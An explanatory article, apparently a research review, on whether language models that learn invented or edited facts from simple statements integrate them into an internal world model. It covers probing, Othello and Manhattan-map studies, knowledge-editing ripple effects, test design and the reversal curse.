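# Does learning facts from simple statements refine a language model's internal world model?

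## What would it mean for a stated fact to change a model's picture of the world?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It learns many facts from the very large body of writing it is trained on, including that Paris is the capital of France. Developers can add facts later by training the model on more text. The plainest such text is a simple declarative statement, a short sentence that asserts one fact without argument or context. An example is "The capital of Andoria is Copperton." Both names are invented, so the fact cannot have been in the model's original training text.

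With enough repetition, a model will learn to complete the sentence "Copperton is the capital of Andoria" correctly, but this doesn't show that anything else about the model has changed. A person who learns this fact can also say which country Copperton is in, will guess that the ministries are there, and will notice something wrong if someone later calls Copperton a village in Peru. A stated fact refines a model's "world model" if learning it has consequences of this kind, rather than only making one string of words more likely.

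### How a model holds a fact

A language model trains on a single task, predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. After "The best pet is a", it should give "dog" and "cat" high probabilities. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output, to make the token that actually came next more likely. The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that a model trained this way learns a distinction only if doing so improves its predictions. Training on the Andoria sentence directly rewards the model only for predicting "Copperton" after "The capital of Andoria is".

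A fact is in a model's weights if the model learnt it in training, and in context if it appears in the prompt. A model that has "The capital of Andoria is Copperton" in its prompt can copy the name from there. If the sentence is removed and the question is asked again, the name can only come from the weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training an already trained model further on a smaller set of texts, such as a few hundred sentences about Andoria. Fine-tuning with a low-rank adapter takes less computing power because it leaves the original weights as they were and trains a small set of extra ones alongside them.

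A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each token position, each layer produces a hidden state, which is a list of numbers. The largest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has 48 layers and 1,600 numbers in each hidden state. Beckmann and Queloz sketch how such a model could store a fact. In their example, one direction in the space of hidden states stands for the Golden Gate Bridge and another for being in San Francisco. When the signal for the bridge is strong, weights inside a layer can add a signal for San Francisco, which later layers use to predict the next word. The sketch is idealised because real models use far more directions than a hidden state has numbers, so the directions overlap and interfere.

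Researchers have two main tools for looking inside a model. A linear probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to predict a property from hidden states. It multiplies the numbers in a hidden state by fitted coefficients and adds them up, and a positive total might mean "this city is in Europe". Activation patching replaces one hidden state with another during a run to find out what that state causes. A researcher might save the hidden state at "Italy" from a run on "The capital of Italy is", write it over the one at "France" in "The capital of France is", and see whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. For the same purpose, some researchers edit a hidden state directly instead of copying one from another run.

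### Two senses of "world model"

*When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) notes that the term "world model" has no precise definition. Much of the literature uses it in one of two senses. In the internal sense, a model has a world model if its hidden states contain structure that represents things and their relations. In the behavioural sense, it has one if its answers to many different questions are consistent with a single picture of the world.

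Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give the internal sense an exact form. Let W be the world, and α the process that turns the world into text. The early layers of the network, f₁, turn the text into hidden states. Now pick a simplified picture M, say the latitude and longitude of every city, and let φ be the function that takes the world to that picture. The hidden states contain the world model M if there is a simple function g, such as a linear probe, for which

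φ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α.

Reading the picture from the hidden states then gives the same result as looking it up in the world. The function g has to be simple because a complicated enough g could compute the picture itself. Li and colleagues add further conditions to keep the definition from being empty. The world model counts as learned only if no equally simple function could compute M directly from the input, as emergent only if no simple function could compute M from the output, and as causal only if M determines some aspect of the network's output.

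Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the clearest statement of the behavioural sense in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They consider worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them, such as a board game or a street map. A model recovers such a world if, after any valid sequence, it accepts exactly the continuations that the true state allows. This yields two tests. The compression test is whether the model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. The distinction test is whether it accepts different sets of continuations after two sequences that lead to different states.

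A model can behave well without having an internal model of the world. Li and colleagues give the example of a program that predicts every board position in tic-tac-toe from a long lookup table of move sequences. It would be unhelpful to credit this program with a model of the game. Internal structure may also fail to affect behaviour, since a probe may find a map in some of the numbers in a hidden state while the later layers use only the others. A successful probe therefore shows little about whether the model uses the map until somebody has also edited the hidden state and seen the output change.

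### Othello, maps and taxis

The best-known case of internal structure comes from the board game Othello. In 2022 Kenneth Li, Aspen Hopkins and colleagues trained a small GPT-2-style model on game transcripts, which list the moves but don't show the board or give the rules. The researchers withheld every game with a certain opening, a quarter of all possible games, and Beckmann and Queloz recount that the model still produced legal moves after that opening. Linear probes for black and white discs did badly, but slightly more complex probes could determine what was on each square from the model's hidden states, with an error rate as low as 1.7 per cent. A year later Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that linear probes worked when they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". Both teams then edited the hidden states to flip or erase a disc, and the model switched to moves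 that were legal only on the altered board.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) applied probing to ordinary language models and found that linear probes could recover latitude, longitude and historical period from Llama 2, a family of models from Meta. This suggests that a model might place a new city on a map it already has. But Li and colleagues hold that more work is needed to show that the model learnt this map in their sense. Simple counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear picture of geography, so the map may already have been in the data. Both studies are now old, and the Othello result concerns a closed world of 64 squares. Even there, Nanda and colleagues saw the model rely less on its representation of the board towards the end of a game, perhaps because simpler rules of thumb were enough.

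Vafa and colleagues raised the most serious doubt. They turned records of New York taxi trips into lists of directions across a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, and trained GPT-2-style models from scratch to predict the next turn. The models did very well on the usual checks. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and a linear probe recovered the current intersection in more than 90 per cent of cases. But they did poorly on compression. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from the best model's routes, the map had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Small disturbances also broke the models trained on shortest paths. When the researchers replaced one turn in a hundred with the legal turn that the model ranked lowest, the share of valid rides fell from 99 to 66 per cent, and at one in ten it fell to 6 per cent.

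Vafa and colleagues explain why the usual checks missed this with a version of Connect Four played on a very tall board, where a column closes only when it is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random uses no information about the position, yet with a thousand rows it names a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. We learn very little about a model's picture of the world from a test whose right answer is the same in almost every state. The team also gave seating puzzles to large language models. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 out of 1 on compression, because it often treated two descriptions of the same situation as allowing different continuations. GPT-4 was released in 2023, so its score is not evidence about current models, but the point about method still applies.

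Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) published a direct reply in September, *World Modeling in Transformers*. They examined the model that had learnt from random walks through Manhattan and found that it contained a faithful map. They could identify 99.6 per cent of the intersections from hidden states with at least 90 per cent accuracy. They also changed the taxi's position in the model's internal representation by subtracting the direction for its current intersection and adding the direction for another. The model then chose the correct turn for the new position in 93 per cent of 200 test scenes, against 8 per cent when they used random intersections. On their account, the model has an accurate map but sometimes misrepresents where the taxi is on it. The directions for thousands of intersections overlap, and the signal for the true position weakens late in a long ride when the goal is still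 far off, so the signal for a wrong intersection can become stronger. Such situations make up 0.1 per cent of the training data and 5.4 per cent of one of the tests.

The reply is convincing for that one model, but a comparison of the three training sets shows that it does not apply to the others. The behaviour scores come from Vafa and colleagues, and the internal measurements come from Beckmann and colleagues, who used a different readout from Vafa's probe and a stricter count.

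| Rides in the training data | Legal next turn | Compression score | Valid rides, 75% adversarial detours | Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy | Streets a probe recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 0.10 | 0% | 12.7% | 23.5% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 0.05 | 0% | 17.1% | 12.2% |
| Random walks | 100% | 0.50 | 51% | 99.6% | 89.2% |

The models that behaved worst do have poor maps. When Beckmann and colleagues kept reinforcing the correct position inside the random-walk model, its compression score rose only from 0.52 to 0.69, so a good part of the shortfall remained. Vafa's verdict mostly stands as a description of behaviour, but the reply shows that muddled answers don't necessarily mean a muddled map. The training objective may also matter. On the same random walks, *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports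 a more consistent map from a model that also learnt to predict its own next hidden state.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) taught an already trained model something new, which none of these taxi experiments did, so their result bears more closely on stated facts. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, on ten million simulated solar systems until it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. Then they fine-tuned it on a small sample of the forces acting on the planets. If the model had already been working with masses, distances and velocities, a few examples should have been enough for it to extend Newton's law to the rest. Instead, its force predictions were poor, and the formula that best described them made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to the next. In Othello,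 models adapted to new tasks tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the taxi model, which also had a good map, so grouping alone does not show that a map is missing. Still, the orbit result is a warning that a model can do its original task very well and yet absorb new information in a way that ignores the structure of the subject. The networks were small and had never seen ordinary text, which limits how far the result applies to language models.

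### Recital, use and integration

Training a model on a sentence can have three outcomes, which are easy to confuse because the model can do equally well on the sentence itself in all three cases.

Recital is the least. The model completes "The capital of Andoria is" with "Copperton", and perhaps answers a close paraphrase.

A model uses a fact when it draws on it to answer a question that the original sentence does not directly answer. For example, a model that has learned that Copperton is the capital of Andoria should say that a visitor to Copperton is in Andoria. If told that a minister works in the capital of Andoria, it should place her in Copperton. Models can fail at this even in the simplest cases. In the reversal curse, a model trained on "A is B" fails to produce A when asked about B.

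Integration means that the model's hidden states represent Copperton the same way they represent cities it already knew. A probe fitted on real capitals would then also identify Copperton as a capital, and an edit that changes the model's answers about a real city would change its answers about Copperton in the same way. Experimenters have looked for this with invented cities.

Use corresponds to the behavioural sense of "world model" and integration to the internal sense, and a model can have either without the other. It might answer several questions about Copperton through separate associations formed by chance in training, without placing the city on any internal map. It might also represent Copperton in the right region of its hidden states but not use that information when it answers.

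The distinction between reciting and using has a precedent in the philosophy of mind. Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, asked what separates beliefs from other mental states that carry information and help to produce beliefs. English speakers can tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical, presumably by drawing on stored information about grammar, but they cannot state the rules. Stich called the states that store such information subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief. They differ from beliefs in two ways. A person can normally report what she believes, and beliefs are "inferentially promiscuous": given suitable further beliefs, almost any belief can help to produce almost any other. Someone who believes that p, and comes to believe that if p then q, may well conclude that q. Information about grammar does not combine with a person's beliefs in this way. A model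 that can recite the Andoria sentence but do nothing more with it would meet the first standard and fail the second, whereas Stich's clearest examples fail both. Stich also conceded that people do not draw every inference open to them. One missed conclusion is therefore weak evidence that a fact is isolated, and a fair test needs many questions of different kinds.

Beckmann and Queloz use a more recent term, developed for language models. In their account, a model has "state-of-the-world understanding" when it has internal links between the things it represents and these links match how the world is. In the static form, training sets the connection once and for all, as in their example "Marie Curie was a physicist". In the dynamic form, the model updates its picture as events unfold, as the Othello model does with each move. A stated fact about Andoria belongs to the static form. Static understanding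 in this sense is more than reciting a fact, but it doesn't guarantee that the model can use the fact. The mechanism they describe links the bridge to San Francisco without providing a link back, so a model could have this understanding and still be unable to answer a question that starts from the city and asks for the bridge.

### New things and changed facts

A sentence about Andoria adds to the model's picture of the world. It introduces a country and a city, and contradicts nothing the model learnt earlier. "The capital of France is Lyon" would have to revise the picture, as would a true report that a country has a new head of state. In both cases the old answer is already in the weights, a great deal of training text supports it, and many other facts depend on it. For the capital of France, these include where the parliament sits, which river runs through the capital, and where an ambassador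 to France would live.

How hard it is to correct a fact depends on how the model stores what it knows. When researchers flipped one disc in the Othello model's internal board, its choice of moves changed to match, because it worked out its moves from that board. If a model's picture of France were like that board, changing the capital would also change the model's answers about which river runs through the capital and where the ambassador lives. If the picture is closer to a large collection of separate links, each link needs its own correction, and a model can name Lyon as the capital while still placing the ambassador in Paris.

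Experiments that correct known facts therefore have a different weakness as evidence from experiments that use invented ones. A correction may fail only because a lot of old text supports the old answer, however good the model's picture of the world is. Invented facts have no old answer to compete with, which is one reason experimenters like them, but a model has very little to reason with when a country appears in only one sentence.

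## How can one test whether a fact was understood or only memorised?

Most experiments with invented facts train a model on sentences that state a made-up fact, such as the capital of Andoria, then ask it questions that never appeared in training, without the sentence in the prompt. The score on these questions means little without two comparisons. The floor is the model's score before it was trained on the fact. It may already answer that Copperton is a town because the name sounds like one, in which case the training did not produce that answer. The ceiling is the model's score before that training but with the fact in its prompt. If the model fails even then, the question is too hard or the sentence holds too little information, so a failure after training is not evidence about how the model stored the fact.

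In *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* (2023), Onoe, Zhang and colleagues applied this plan to things too recent for their models to know. They fine-tuned a model on a one-sentence definition, such as one describing Dracula as a television horror drama, and then had it fill a gap in a different sentence. For "Dracula makes me feel ...", the options included "athletic", "brave" and the right answer, "scared". They wrote 170 such questions, called Entity Inferences, about television series, natural disasters and made-up people, and designed them to be easy for anyone who had read the definition. A harder set, ECBD, has 1,000 gapped sentences from Wikipedia. ECBD-Easy has 152 in which the missing words also appear in the definition.

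On the Wikipedia sentences they measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. They also tried putting the definition of some unrelated thing in the prompt, to check that any gain came from the content. These are the results for GPT-Neo, an open model from 2021 with 1.3 billion parameters:

| Condition | Entity Inferences, accuracy | ECBD, perplexity | ECBD-Easy, perplexity |
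|---|---|---|---|
| Before training (floor) | 34.1% | 38.8 | 21.1 |
| After fine-tuning on the definition | 57.7% | 36.8 | 12.1 |
| Definition in the prompt (ceiling) | 60.0% | 22.5 | 3.2 |
| Unrelated definition in the prompt | 27.7% | 55.1 | 35.7 |

Fine-tuning covered about nine tenths of the distance from floor to ceiling on the handwritten questions, but only an eighth on the Wikipedia sentences. It covered half on the easy Wikipedia sentences, where the answer was already in the training text. The definition also contains the answer to 92 of the 170 handwritten questions, and the model improved more on those. In such cases, training only has to make the words of the answer more likely, and the model doesn't need to infer anything. One remedy is to train on twenty invented countries at once, so that all twenty capitals become equally familiar and the model can't pick out Copperton by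 familiarity alone.

The comparisons need careful interpretation. GPT-2 XL scored slightly higher after fine-tuning (64.7 per cent) than with the definition in its prompt (64.1 per cent), so the prompted score is not a strict ceiling. For T5, an unrelated definition lowered perplexity on the easy sentences exactly as much as the right one did, so the ceiling there had nothing to do with the fact. GPT-Neo improved, but its accuracy on questions about other things fell from 34.1 to 18.3 per cent. All three models date from 2019 to 2021 and have fewer than two billion parameters, so their scores are out of date, but the test design is still good.

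### One fact, eight questions

Suppose a researcher trains a model on many copies of "The capital of Andoria is Copperton" and, in separate documents, on "Ilsa Marn is the president of Andoria." She could then test in eight ways whether the model understood the fact about the capital or only memorised it.

| Test | Question and right answer | What a pass shows | What a failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
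| Recall | "The capital of Andoria is ..." (Copperton) | The model can reproduce the sentence | The training did not work, so the other tests mean little |
| Paraphrase | "Which city does Andoria have as its capital?" (Copperton) | The fact is not tied to one wording | The model learnt a string of words |
| Reversal | "Copperton is the capital of which country?" (Andoria) | The model can reach the fact from either name | The link runs only from country to city |
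| Negation | "True or false: Copperton is not the capital of Andoria." (False) | The model takes account of "not" | It may react only to two names that belong together |
| Common knowledge | "Where are the foreign embassies in Andoria?" (Probably Copperton) | The model combines the fact with what it knows about capitals | The fact may have no link to the idea of a capital |
| Two hops | "What is the capital of the country that Ilsa Marn leads?" (Copperton) | The model can join two facts it learnt apart | One fact is missing, or the model has both and cannot join them |
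| Unchanged subject | "The capital of Norway is ..." (Oslo) | The training changed Andoria and left Norway alone | "Copperton" has become an answer to any question about capitals |
| Practical task | "Plan a trip for a diplomat who must meet Andoria's foreign minister." (Goes to Copperton) | The model uses the fact when nobody asks for it | It can answer questions about the fact but does not apply it |

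"Copperton" is the right answer to five of these questions, so a model that had only learnt to say "Copperton" whenever Andoria or a capital came up would pass all five. Only the questions about reversal, negation and Norway would reveal this, so a test made up entirely of "consequences" can greatly overstate what a model understands. A model can get the negation question right half the time by guessing, and some models tend to answer "true" whatever the statement. It is safer to ask the question with and without the "not" and give credit only if both answers are right.

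Some right answers may also come from prior expectations that the floor does not fully reveal, for example if training makes the model more willing to guess. The researcher can guard against this by teaching half of her models that the capital is Copperton and the other half that it is Millbrook. If the models' answers about embassies and diplomats match the capital they were taught, prior expectations cannot explain them.

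A researcher can average the eight results or count a fact as learnt only if the model passes every test. If a model passes each test 80 per cent of the time and its failures are independent, its average is 80 per cent, but it passes all eight tests for only 17 per cent of facts (0.8 to the power of eight). Someone who reads only the average will think the model has mostly understood what it was taught, although it fails at least one test for about five facts out of six.

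### Measuring a shift in probability

A model may move towards the right answer without reaching it, so researchers look at probabilities instead of final answers. Let S be the statement in the training text and q a consequence of it. The simplest measure is how much training changes log p(q), the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to q. This measure is not enough on its own, because training on S makes the words of S more likely almost everywhere.

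Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, found that a language model can carry a newly learned word into unrelated contexts. They trained models from the PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama families on 1,320 short texts, one at a time. After learning a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, a model wrote that polluted water can be vermilion too. The effect was strong when the model had given the key word a probability below about one in a thousand before training, and weak otherwise. Their key words were real, but an invented city name would surely fall below that threshold, so the problem is probably worst in experiments with invented facts.

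The measure therefore subtracts the change for a control c, a sentence that resembles q in form and wording but does not follow from S:

effect of S on q = [log p_after(q) − log p_before(q)] − [log p_after(c) − log p_before(c)].

If training raises the probability of "Copperton" after "The foreign embassies in Andoria are in" from 0.001 to 0.020, it has grown by a factor of 20, or 3.0 in natural logarithms. Suppose that after the same words about Belmora, another invented country, it rises from 0.001 to 0.008, a factor of 8, or 2.1. Then most of the apparent inference is the model producing a familiar word more often, and only the remaining 0.9, a factor of 2.5, is specific to Andoria.

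The control can also be a second model. Meinke and Evans (2023), in *Tell, don't show*, trained Llama 2 on conversations in which an assistant refuses to give medical advice, and added statements that it should give advice about certain parts of the body. To isolate the effect of the statements, they compared this model with one trained on the same conversations without them, measuring the log-odds of a reply beginning with "Sure" instead of "Sorry". The statements moved the log-odds by 0.58 in the expected direction. Meinke and Evans equate this to a rise in the chance of "Sure" from 1 per cent to 3 per cent, though the usual conversion gives just under 2 per cent. At either figure the model would still almost always refuse, so a test of its answers alone would miss the effect.

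Accuracy and likelihood can disagree in other ways as well. Each row below gives the probabilities of the right answer and its strongest rival.

| Case | Before: Copperton / Millbrook | After: Copperton / Millbrook | Accuracy | Likelihood of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large shift, same answer | 0.01 / 0.60 | 0.20 / 0.50 | Stays at 0 | Rises twentyfold |
| Tiny shift, new answer | 0.30 / 0.31 | 0.32 / 0.31 | Goes from 0 to 1 | Rises by 7% |
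| Right answer wins while losing ground | 0.20 / 0.25 | 0.10 / 0.05 | Goes from 0 to 1 | Halves |

The last case can happen in a multiple-choice test, where only the listed options count and the missing probability has gone to unlisted replies such as "I don't know". Likelihood is better for detecting small amounts of inference, and accuracy is better for judging whether a user would notice any difference. A statistically reliable shift in likelihood that changes no answers is poor evidence that the model has understood anything.

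### Do the related answers agree?

In *Methods for Measuring, Updating, and Visualizing Factual Beliefs in Language Models*, Hase, Diab and colleagues (2023) used several measures of how well a model's answers about related facts agree. Paraphrase consistency is the share of pairs of rewordings that get the same answer, right or wrong. Entailment accuracy is the share of correct answers about what follows from a fact, counted only when the model gets the fact itself right. For example, "A viper is a vertebrate" implies "A viper has a brain". But being a vertebrate does not determine whether a viper is venomous, so a change in the model's answer about whether it is a vertebrate should not change its answer about venom.

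Their models had only about 100 million parameters, and had gone through fine-tuning for true-or-false questions or question answering. Entailment accuracy was 85.6 per cent, which looks respectable. But a model can get there by judging each sentence separately, so they also tested the contrapositive. A model that denies that an animal has a brain should deny that it is a vertebrate. The models did so 16.5 per cent of the time, partly because they were too ready to answer "true". (The inverse would not be a fair test. That something is not a vertebrate doesn't prove that it has no brain.)

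They then moved from pairs of statements to whole collections by drawing belief graphs. Each statement is a point in the graph, and an arrow from A to B means that changing the model's verdict on A also changed its verdict on B. To find the arrows, they took one statement at a time, fine-tuned the model until it reversed its verdict on that statement, and checked which other verdicts had changed. With 10,444 factual claims they got 1.88 million arrows and could see no good reason for most of the ones they inspected. For example, changing the model's verdict on which album a pop song came from also changed its verdict on who wrote the film *Despicable Me 2*.

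Hase and colleagues summarised the graphs with a score they call update-transitivity, which measures how often changing A changes C when changing A changes B and changing B changes C. The score was 67 per cent for one collection and 24 per cent for another. They argue that a logically consistent model should normally score 100 per cent, except where changing A also changes another belief on which the link between B and C depends. A more basic flaw is that a model would also score 100 per cent if every edit reversed every verdict. The arrows between unrelated facts are more informative than the score, because they show why a researcher who finds that training on S changed q should also check many statements unrelated to S.

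Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, made the checks more systematic. Knowledge editing means changing a chosen fact in a model, either by altering selected weights directly or by brief fine-tuning. One of their edits gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. They test the result against six criteria:

- **Logical generalisation:** Prince must now be Carminowe's sibling too.
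- **Compositionality I:** a question about the profession of Prince's sibling should lead to Carminowe's profession.
- **Compositionality II:** the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, should have Carminowe as a sibling.
- **Subject aliasing:** the edit should also hold for "Prince Roger Nelson".
- **Preservation:** Prince's real sister, Tyka Nelson, should still be his sister.
- **Relation specificity:** his mother should stay the same.

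An edit that changed nothing would still pass the checks on his sister and his mother, so Cohen and colleagues score only edits that took hold. They also use only questions whose underlying facts the model had already learned, since it would be unfair to fail a model on Carminowe's profession if it had never learned it. This filtering is sensible but makes models harder to compare. For recently changed facts, it kept 29 per cent of the questions for GPT-2 and 55 per cent for GPT-3, so the two models were tested on different questions. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which still uses the six criteria, also warns about comparisons, because its scores come from sets of 18 to 99 edits, depending on the model and method.

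The models of 2023 averaged between 38 and 66 per cent after edits to their weights, and did better with the new fact in the prompt. Scores on aliases were 87 per cent or more. Scores on logical generalisation depended on how famous the subject was. With one editing method on the model GPT-J, they were 53.8 per cent for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones, about whom a model has many more connected facts to revise. Newer methods have not removed the pattern. *SUIT* (2025) reports that one of them, AlphaEdit, scored 100 per cent on aliases, 21 per cent on logical generalisation and zero on Compositionality II after 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects. An edited model can thus give the new fact about Prince when a question uses his full name, but fail to give it when the question describes him as the founder of his record label.

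### When a consequence is only probable

Many of the consequences people care about don't strictly follow from the fact learnt. A country's embassies are usually in its capital, but in the Netherlands they are in The Hague and the capital is Amsterdam. A model that learns Andoria's capital and places its embassies in another city has therefore not contradicted what it learnt. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) gives a harder case. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, should it conclude that both are American, or both Canadian? Nobody can say which answer a test should count as correct. Even when it is clear which way a probability should move, it may not be clear how far. Learning that a new species is a vertebrate should change the probability that it is venomous, but few people could say by how much.

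Their solution was to build a small world in which the right probability can be calculated. They took people, places and other items from the database Wikidata, and made some properties depend on others, so that a person's place of education affects her likely occupation. They trained a model with 83 million parameters from scratch on 204 million tokens of simple sentences about this world. A separate statistical model counted the same sentences and worked out what an ideal reasoner should believe after any new fact:

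p(occupation) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school), summed over all possible schools.

In one edit, the writer Grace Stone Coates went to San Salvador University instead of her original place of education. Suppose that 60 per cent of San Salvador's graduates in this world are politicians, against 10 per cent of people educated elsewhere, and that the new fact is 95 per cent certain. The probability that she is a politician should then be 0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 57.5 per cent. A model that says 100 per cent has overreacted, and one that stays at 10 per cent has not reacted at all. (These percentages are made up for illustration.)

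In cases where the new fact should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, the edited model reproduced the fact every time but answered the related question correctly 1 per cent of the time. Its average error against the ideal probabilities on those questions rose from 0.34 to 0.59. After learning "Coates was educated at San Salvador University", the model also did not assign a higher probability to "Coates was educated at San Salvador University is true".

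This is a very clear case of a model reciting facts without using them, but the test is harsher than it looks. The training text had also stated each person's occupation directly, many times. The formula leaves out those statements and uses only the school. Someone who had read repeatedly that Coates was a Hollywood producer might reasonably still believe it after learning where she studied. A fairer test would use an invented person about whom the model knew only her school. The failures of logic are even weaker evidence. The probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to one, but the model's totals were off by 0.22 on average before any edit and 0.23 afterwards, so it had probably never learnt what "not" means.

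Outside such a small world, a researcher can use the model's own answers as the standard. She puts the Andoria sentence in the prompt and records the probabilities the model gives to various cities for the embassies. She then checks how close the model trained on that sentence comes to these probabilities without the sentence in its prompt. This tests whether the model draws the same conclusions from the fact in its weights as from the fact in context, and she doesn't have to decide how likely an embassy is to be in a capital.

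The probabilities may still be misleading. Hase and colleagues point out that a model can express 80 per cent confidence either by giving an answer a probability of 0.8 or by giving a probability of 1 to the answer followed by "I am 80% sure of it". Training may change one of these without changing the other, so for chat models it makes sense to record both.

### Reasoning aloud and keeping quiet

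A chain of thought, the steps a model writes out before its answer, can hide a failure to connect facts in the weights. Asked for the capital of the country that Ilsa Marn leads, a model might write that she is the president of Andoria, then that the capital of Andoria is Copperton, and then give the answer. Each step is simple recall. Once the model has written the first sentence, it is reasoning from text in its context, just as if the researcher had supplied it. The right answer shows that the model can retrieve both facts and combine them in writing, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the two facts are connected in the weights.

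*RIPPLECOT* (2024) deliberately uses written-out reasoning to improve answers to questions of this sort. Although this is a good way to get better answers from a model, it is a poor way to find out what training did to it. The obvious precaution is to require the answer as the first word and to report scores with and without reasoning. The same precaution is needed for models that reason out of the user's sight before they reply.

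A model may also draw a conclusion but not state it. Cohen and colleagues sorted 200 failures of an edited LLaMA model. The model repeated the old answer in 20.5 per cent of them, gave a wrong or irrelevant answer in 34.5 per cent, and declined to answer in 45 per cent, with phrases such as "unknown" or "a mystery". When the new fact was in the prompt instead of the weights, refusals made up 71 per cent of the failures. Refusals can also lower the upper bound, which is the score a model gets with the fact in its prompt. Even then, GPT-3 got only about a third of the logical questions right on two of the three sets of edits, and it declined to answer 49 in a sample of 100 such questions.

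A model may refuse to answer even if it has made the connection, because it was trained to be cautious or because it thinks Andoria is fictional. The second reason concerns belief more than inference. Forcing a choice between Copperton and an equally familiar name, Millbrook, avoids some of these problems, as does comparing the probabilities the model assigns to the two names. If the model still shows no preference, the remaining option is to examine its hidden states.

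## Does a model that learns "A is B" also know that B is A?

In 2023, three research teams independently found that language models almost completely fail to reverse a fact they have seen in only one order. They fail even though reversal looks like the easiest test of whether a model can use a new fact, since getting from Copperton back to Andoria requires no second fact and no knowledge of what capitals are for.

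### Invented celebrities

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, gave the failure its name. They used GPT-4 to make up names and descriptions of celebrities and paired them at random. Thirty facts always put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Thirty others always put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Another thirty appeared in both orders, in separate documents, to give the model a chance to learn that such sentences can be turned round. Every fact had thirty paraphrases in each order it appeared in, which made 3,600 short documents. After fine-tuning GPT-3 on all of them, the researchers asked about the first two groups in ten new phrasings per fact. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, scored as follows:

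| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50 per cent score is low partly because the answer is a whole description, which is harder to match exactly than a name. In the reverse direction, the model did no better than picking names from the training set at random.

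A score of zero can hide a small shift in probability, so Berglund and colleagues also looked at log-probabilities. They gave the model the description from a name-first fact, then compared the right name with a random wrong name from the training set. In twelve runs, three for each of four model sizes, they found no statistically significant difference. In eleven of the twelve, the right name was on average slightly less likely than the wrong one. Thirty facts are too few to rule out a tiny effect, but the averages don't even lean the right way. (The team did not run this comparison on description-first facts.)

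GPT-3 could reverse the facts when they were in the prompt, so the questions were not too hard for it. After three worked examples, all four sizes of the model scored 100 per cent, except that the smallest scored 97 per cent on facts that gave the description first.

The researchers tried several ways to get the models to generalise. They included the paraphrases, because earlier work had found that they help, and the thirty facts in both orders. They ran the smallest GPT-3 with twenty combinations of learning rate and batch size, and Llama-7b with twelve. They enlarged the dataset to 40,000 documents and tried prompt tuning, which leaves the weights unchanged and trains artificial input placed before the text. None of this helped. They acknowledge that some untried setting might still work, but the scores stayed flat across model sizes, so there was no sign that a bigger model of the same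 kind would do better.

### Reversed instructions and famous parents

The same team also found the order effect in instructions, not just in statements of identity. They made 1,100 question-and-answer pairs, such as a question about a favourite childhood book with the answer "Charlotte's Web". One set of instructions named the question first ("Answer this question with this answer"), and the other named the answer first ("Answer with this when you see this question"). For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, so that the model could see how to follow the instruction. The team used the remaining 100 as the test. Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters scored above 80 per cent when the instruction had named the question first, and below 7 per cent when it had named the answer first. The few correct answers in the second case were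 probably luck, since a model can sometimes give the right answer by repeating another one on the same topic.

In their best-known experiment, which involved no fine-tuning, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities from the film database IMDb. It was right 79 per cent of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked it to name a child of each of these parents, and it gave the celebrity's name at least once in ten tries in 33 per cent of cases. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but couldn't name him when asked who her son is.

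This is only indirect evidence for the reversal curse. The researchers suspect that GPT-4's training text usually mentions the celebrity before the parent, but they could not check. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, which could have led it to withhold some answers. Llama models without any such training also did much better at naming the parent than the child, so that training cannot explain the whole gap. The two percentages are also based on different sets of pairs. The reverse test used only the 1,573 pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the forward direction. Its forward score on those pairs is 100 per cent by construction, so the comparison was bound to favour that direction.

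### The same result by other methods

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, found the order effect without training a model on anything new. They used influence functions on Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. An influence function uses the finished model to estimate how its output would change if its training data contained one more text, which takes far less computation than training again.

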